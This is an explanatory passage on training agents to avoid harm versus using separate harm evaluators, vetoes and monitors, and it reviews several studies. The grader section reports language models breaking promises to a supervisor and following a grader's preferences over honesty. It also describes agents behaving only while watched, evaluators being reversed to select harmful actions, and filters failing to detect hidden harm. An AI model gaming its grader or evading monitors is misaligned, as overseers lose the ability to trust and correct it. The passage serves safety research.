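A penalty applied during training lies between the two. With a 10-point reward penalty, the pavement's Q-value settles at −1. If the developer then removes the evaluator but the agent keeps learning, an agent that chooses by softmax with a scaling factor of 1 at first tries the pavement only about once in 9,000 deliveries. Each time, it earns the full 9 points, and the pavement's Q-value moves a tenth of the way towards 9. After 22 such trips, the pavement is its first choice again. This takes about 15,000 deliveries in total, because the trips become more frequent as the Q-value rises. If the agent stops learning when the evaluator is removed, the Q-value stays at −1 and the agent continues to avoid the pavement.

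A value penalty may leave less behind, because the update rule can go on using the original Q-values.

The line between a penalty and an ethical reward isn't sharp, because both are numbers added to the task reward. The main difference is that a penalty usually depends on an evaluator's estimate of harm, while an ethical reward usually depends on a program that checks the simulated environment for what the designer has defined as right or wrong.

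### A reward that puts ethics first

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show how to choose such a reward so that ethical objectives come before the task. The agent learns from

task reward + w · (norm penalties + praise)

The norm penalty is −1 each time the agent does something forbidden or fails to do something obligatory. Praise is a reward of up to 1 for a good action, whether or not it is obligatory. The ethical weight w sets how much the penalty and praise count relative to the task.

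In their definition, a policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as any policy could. The guarantee's main condition is that at least one ethical policy exists. If one does, and the environment has a finite number of states and actions, then some weight is large enough that every policy with the highest combined reward is ethical. Among the ethical policies, the agent will prefer the one that does best at the task.

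Their example is a small grid where an agent walks to work and finds rubbish in its way. It can throw the rubbish aside, which hurts another agent if that agent is standing there, or carry it to a bin. Arriving earns 20 points and every other step costs 1. Hitting the other agent breaks a norm, and using the bin earns praise. Three policies matter:

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when w is |
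|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never hit the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last boundary comes from comparing the two most ethical policies. Using the bin wins if 0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w, which means w > 7. The researchers set w to 7.1, and an ordinary Q-learning agent learned to use the bin. (One passage of the paper gives 0.71, which must be a misprint, since the agent would then throw the rubbish regardless.)

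The fall in task value from 4.67 to 0.59 corresponds to arriving only two steps later. The discount factor is 0.7, so one step of delay reduces the value from 4.67 to −1 + 0.7 × 4.67 = 2.27, and a second step reduces it to 0.59.

A weight of 7.1 leaves almost no margin. The bin policy's combined value is 2.29 and the next best is 2.28, so a small error in the learned Q-values could reverse their order. The weight needed also depends on the task reward. If arriving earned 40 points instead of 20, the boundary would move from 7 to 13. At 7.1, the agent would then do best by throwing the rubbish, even though the ethical part of its reward hadn't changed. A developer can choose a much larger weight to be safe, but finding the exact boundary requires working out the best policies for the whole environment, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a city.

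The condition can fail in ordinary situations. The delivery agent cannot guarantee that it will obey a norm against ever injuring anybody, because even waiting carries a 1% risk. It can obey a norm against driving on pavements, but the theorem then guarantees only that the agent stays off pavements. The designer still has to know which actions are dangerous, which is the problem a harm evaluator is meant to solve.

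### Rewards that include other people's wellbeing

Norms require somebody to list actions. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, instead reward an agent for what its actions do to everyone's wellbeing. Their method, PriENE, compares the group before and after each action under three principles:

- **Utilitarianism** looks at the total wellbeing.
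- **Maximin** looks at the wellbeing of the worst-off agent.
- **Egalitarianism** looks at how far everyone is from the average.

Each principle produces a positive, negative or neutral signal, and the agent adds the average of the three to its task reward.

Suppose the signal for each measure is 1 if it improves, −1 if it gets worse and 0 if it stays the same, and three agents have wellbeing of 8, 4 and 3. If the richest agent eats another berry and rises to 9, the total improves, the minimum stays the same and inequality gets worse, so the average signal is 0. If it instead gives a berry to the poorest agent, the richest falls to 7 and the poorest rises to 4. The total stays the same but the minimum and inequality improve, so the average signal is 2/3.

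Woodgate and Ajmeri tested this in a simulation where agents forage for berries and can throw them to one another. Each agent can collect only one colour, and some colours are scarcer.

| What the agents learn from | Inequality (lower is better) | Berries of the worst-off agent | Total berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.1 | 95 |
| Plus utilitarianism | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.1 | 101 |
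| Plus maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.5 | 106 |
| Plus egalitarianism | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.8 | 95 |
| Plus all three (PriENE) | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.6 | 107 |

PriENE agents, which combined the principles, avoided the worst result of each and collected 14% more berries than selfish agents. Utilitarian agents collected more berries but left the worst-off slightly poorer than selfish agents did, while egalitarian agents collected the fewest berries. These are preliminary averages without any measure of spread, so PriENE's small leads over egalitarian agents on inequality and over maximin agents on survival may be due to chance. Every agent in a group also used the same method and knew everyone's wellbeing at each step. A robot among strangers would have to estimate their wellbeing, and its estimates could be as wrong as a harm evaluator's.

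In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used moral rewards to train a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. One reward penalised betraying a partner who had just cooperated, and another counted both players' payoffs. The training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple two-player games. Such games have very few possible actions, so the results are weak evidence of how such training would affect an agent that writes emails or runs commands.

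### Performance, auditing and new situations

In MACHIAVELLI, the agent lost far fewer points when trained with value penalties than it did with blending. But an agent under a veto can lose little if a good harmless action is available, and an ethically trained agent can lose a lot if the designer asks for more than avoiding harm. In the rubbish example, the rule against hitting anyone accounts for most of the ethical agent's lost value, lowering it from 4.67 to 1.43, but praise for the bin removes more than half of what remains.

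Changing values is much easier with a separate evaluator, since a new ethical reward means training the agent again.

An evaluator is also easier to audit than an ethically trained agent, because it scores every action and people can compare those scores with their own judgements. Ethical rewards such as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' are just as easy to read, and arguably easier than a neural network's harm scores, but only tests of the agent's behaviour can show whether it has learned the intended policy.

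The evidence on new situations slightly favours the evaluator. The MACHIAVELLI classifiers worked on games they hadn't seen, whereas each agent was trained and tested on the same game. Instructing a general-purpose language model to act ethically also requires no training for each game. Mujtaba and colleagues asked a small model from 2023, LLaMA 2 7B, to play as a good and moral person. Its violation score fell from 104 to 97, where random play scores 100, but spying rose from 105 to 112. It kept nearly all its points, though it had few to lose. Newer models would probably follow such an instruction better.

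There is less direct evidence about what happens when the evaluator is removed. The Pong agent kept proposing forbidden moves even though the veto blocked them, which shows that long supervision doesn't necessarily change an agent's preferences. For agents trained with penalties, two experiments give some evidence about how well the restraint lasts without the evaluator.

### Turning the evaluator round

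In the blending method, each classifier can be set to discourage or encourage a kind of conduct. Mujtaba and colleagues took the agents trained with value penalties and set the classifiers to encourage violations. The next table shows the results at a blending weight of 0.8, where the classifier determines the choice four times out of five, and includes agents trained on reward alone for comparison.

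| | Penalty-trained | Penalty-trained, steered to violate | Reward alone | Reward alone, steered to violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 98 | 162 | 142 | 159 |
| Killing | 102 | 163 | 162 | 144 |
| Intending harm | 114 | 164 | 172 | 156 |
| Trespassing | 102 | 116 | 197 | 121 |
| Unfairness | 121 | 108 | 172 | 102 |
| All violations | 106 | 111 | 162 | 110 |
| Points | 27.65 | 14.6 | 29.67 | 14.4 |

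In the steered columns, the figures for each kind of violation come from agents steered towards that kind, and the last two rows are averages over all of these agents.

Steering undid most or all of the trained restraint on deception, killing and intending harm. It had much less effect on trespassing, and unfairness fell, probably because the fairness classifier is so poor. Total violations rose only from 106 to 111, compared with 162 for an agent trained on reward alone. The steered agents also lost almost half their points in the game.

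The two groups of steered agents behaved much alike, so penalty training gave little protection once the classifier determined most of the decisions. At a weight of 0.2, some protection remained, and killing stayed at 102. The experiment did not change the agents' Q-values, so setting the weight back to zero would restore the restrained agent. The paper's description of the effect as "erasing" the training is therefore too strong.

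The researchers present this as an advantage, since a developer may discover that the values built into an agent were wrong. It is also a security problem for both approaches. Training an agent to avoid harm doesn't protect against somebody who controls how the system makes its final choice of action, and somebody who reverses the sign of a harm evaluator can use it to select harmful actions. Access to that setting needs as much protection as the agent itself.

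### Agents that learn to please the grader

An agent penalised by a harm evaluator during training can learn either to avoid hurting people or to avoid whatever the evaluator penalises. The two policies earn the same reward unless the evaluator is wrong, in which case the second earns more.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a language model would follow its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

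Telling a model what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because the model may treat the claim as false or detect a test. So the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If a model follows the grader, the two copies will behave differently.

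In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, give these rates of broken promises, each from about 300 attempts:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
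|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader favoured honesty. An ordinary test with an honest grader would therefore have made the later version look better, even though its honesty had become more dependent on the grader.

The same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their handling of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. The trend's strength varied between tasks. Nearly all the tasks involved coding, where models get the most practice at satisfying automated graders, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Models that have had safety training may also behave differently.

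The results suggest that a capable agent trained with harm penalties could learn to satisfy the harm evaluator without learning to avoid harm. More penalties wouldn't necessarily fix this. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward. This problem mainly concerns language-model agents, because the simple agents in the text games have no concept of a grader. Trial and error can still lead simple agents to harmful actions that the evaluator misses.

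A separate evaluator is also vulnerable, because the researchers count a monitor that watches a model in use as a grader. An agent of this kind has a reason to behave while it believes the monitor is there, and to prefer harms the monitor misses. But if the developer keeps the evaluator's verdicts out of the training reward, training at least doesn't teach the agent how to satisfy that evaluator.

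### Can judgment be separated from intelligence?

A more fundamental objection is that no outside check can reliably judge an agent cleverer than itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some language models can receive harmful requests or give harmful answers that no efficient outside filter can tell from harmless ones. They conclude that safety can't come only from filters without access to an AI system's internals, so the system itself must have good judgment.

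A filter normally has to use less compute than the model it checks. If it were just as powerful, the developer could use the filter itself to do the work, and would also have to work out how to make the filter safe.

Ball and colleagues criticise the Scientist AI proposal, in which a predictor without goals checks an agent's actions. By the proposal's own account, the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent, so Ball and colleagues ask why the untrusted agent should be used at all. They also argue that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is, so a system that never acts can't always judge the harm.

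Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Scientist AI* that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world should turn out. Their predictor is meant to have both intelligence and judgment, in the sense that it can estimate harm, but no goal. Ball and colleagues' theorems concern weak or outside filters, not goals, so the two positions conflict less than their titles suggest.

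The question about the untrusted agent also matters less in the later version of the proposal, because the system may not need a separately trained agent. Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into explicit program code that people can audit, and the predictor checks its actions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the same kind of mathematics could be used to build an agent with similar guarantees, so his approach doesn't rule out training agents.

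Several replies are available to anyone who builds an ordinary harm evaluator:

- **The theorems show that some models defeat filters, not that most do.** Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct is contrived. They answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them.
- **A developer can look inside the model.** The theorems cover filters without such access, so tools that read the agent's internal state fall outside them.
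- **A filter can refuse what it doesn't understand.** The results on requests assume that the filter must accept nearly all of a large and varied set of harmless ones. The delivery agent chooses among four routes, which leaves almost no room to hide anything. An agent that writes long programs has plenty.
- **Judging can be easier than doing.** A program can check whether a route crosses a pavement without being able to plan a good route. The theorems show that this advantage isn't guaranteed, but it exists in many practical tasks.

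Ethical training has the same problem, because the people or programs that reward the agent will often miss harm that no efficient filter can detect.

The objection is still strongest when a capable agent deliberately hides harm from its evaluator. Bengio and colleagues don't answer it for that case, because their theorem excludes inputs designed to fool the predictor. They also concede that a model might contain knowledge it can't express in words, which the predictor's explanations wouldn't reveal.

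### When to use either or both

A separate evaluator makes sense when the agent is already finished and retraining it is impractical, when the rules differ between customers or change often, or when the developer must be able to show why the system blocked an action. The evaluator must run before every risky action, and people must be able to recognise the harm in advance.

Training the agent makes more sense when there is no time for a check, as with a robot that must react within milliseconds, or when the connection to the evaluator might fail. It also suits harms that build up over many steps, because the update rule can penalise the earlier decisions that led to them. The developer needs a simulator in which the agent can make its mistakes, and must understand the harm clearly enough to reward the agent for avoiding it.

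For serious harm, a developer should both train the agent to avoid harmful actions and veto the ones it still attempts, using a different evaluator for each. Suppose a trained agent still attempts something harmful in 1% of episodes, and a veto misses 17% of harmful actions. If the errors are independent, the agent causes harm in 0.17% of episodes. But if the same evaluator supplies both the training penalties and the veto, the harmful actions that remain after training may be mostly ones it wrongly scores as safe, and the veto would then stop almost none of them. The veto evaluator should therefore learn from different data and not be used to train the agent.

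Even a good predictor is safer when combined with other checks that fail in different ways. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system in which independent verification and operational controls supplement its risk estimates. For the delivery agent, the controls could include a speed limiter that works without any estimate of harm.

The developer should also test the trained agent in a simulator with the veto switched off. For a language-model agent, the test has to include cases where the model believes that nobody is grading it, or that the grader wants something harmful. If the agent behaves much worse without the veto, it relies mainly on the veto to avoid harm, and the system should stop it whenever the evaluator is unavailable.
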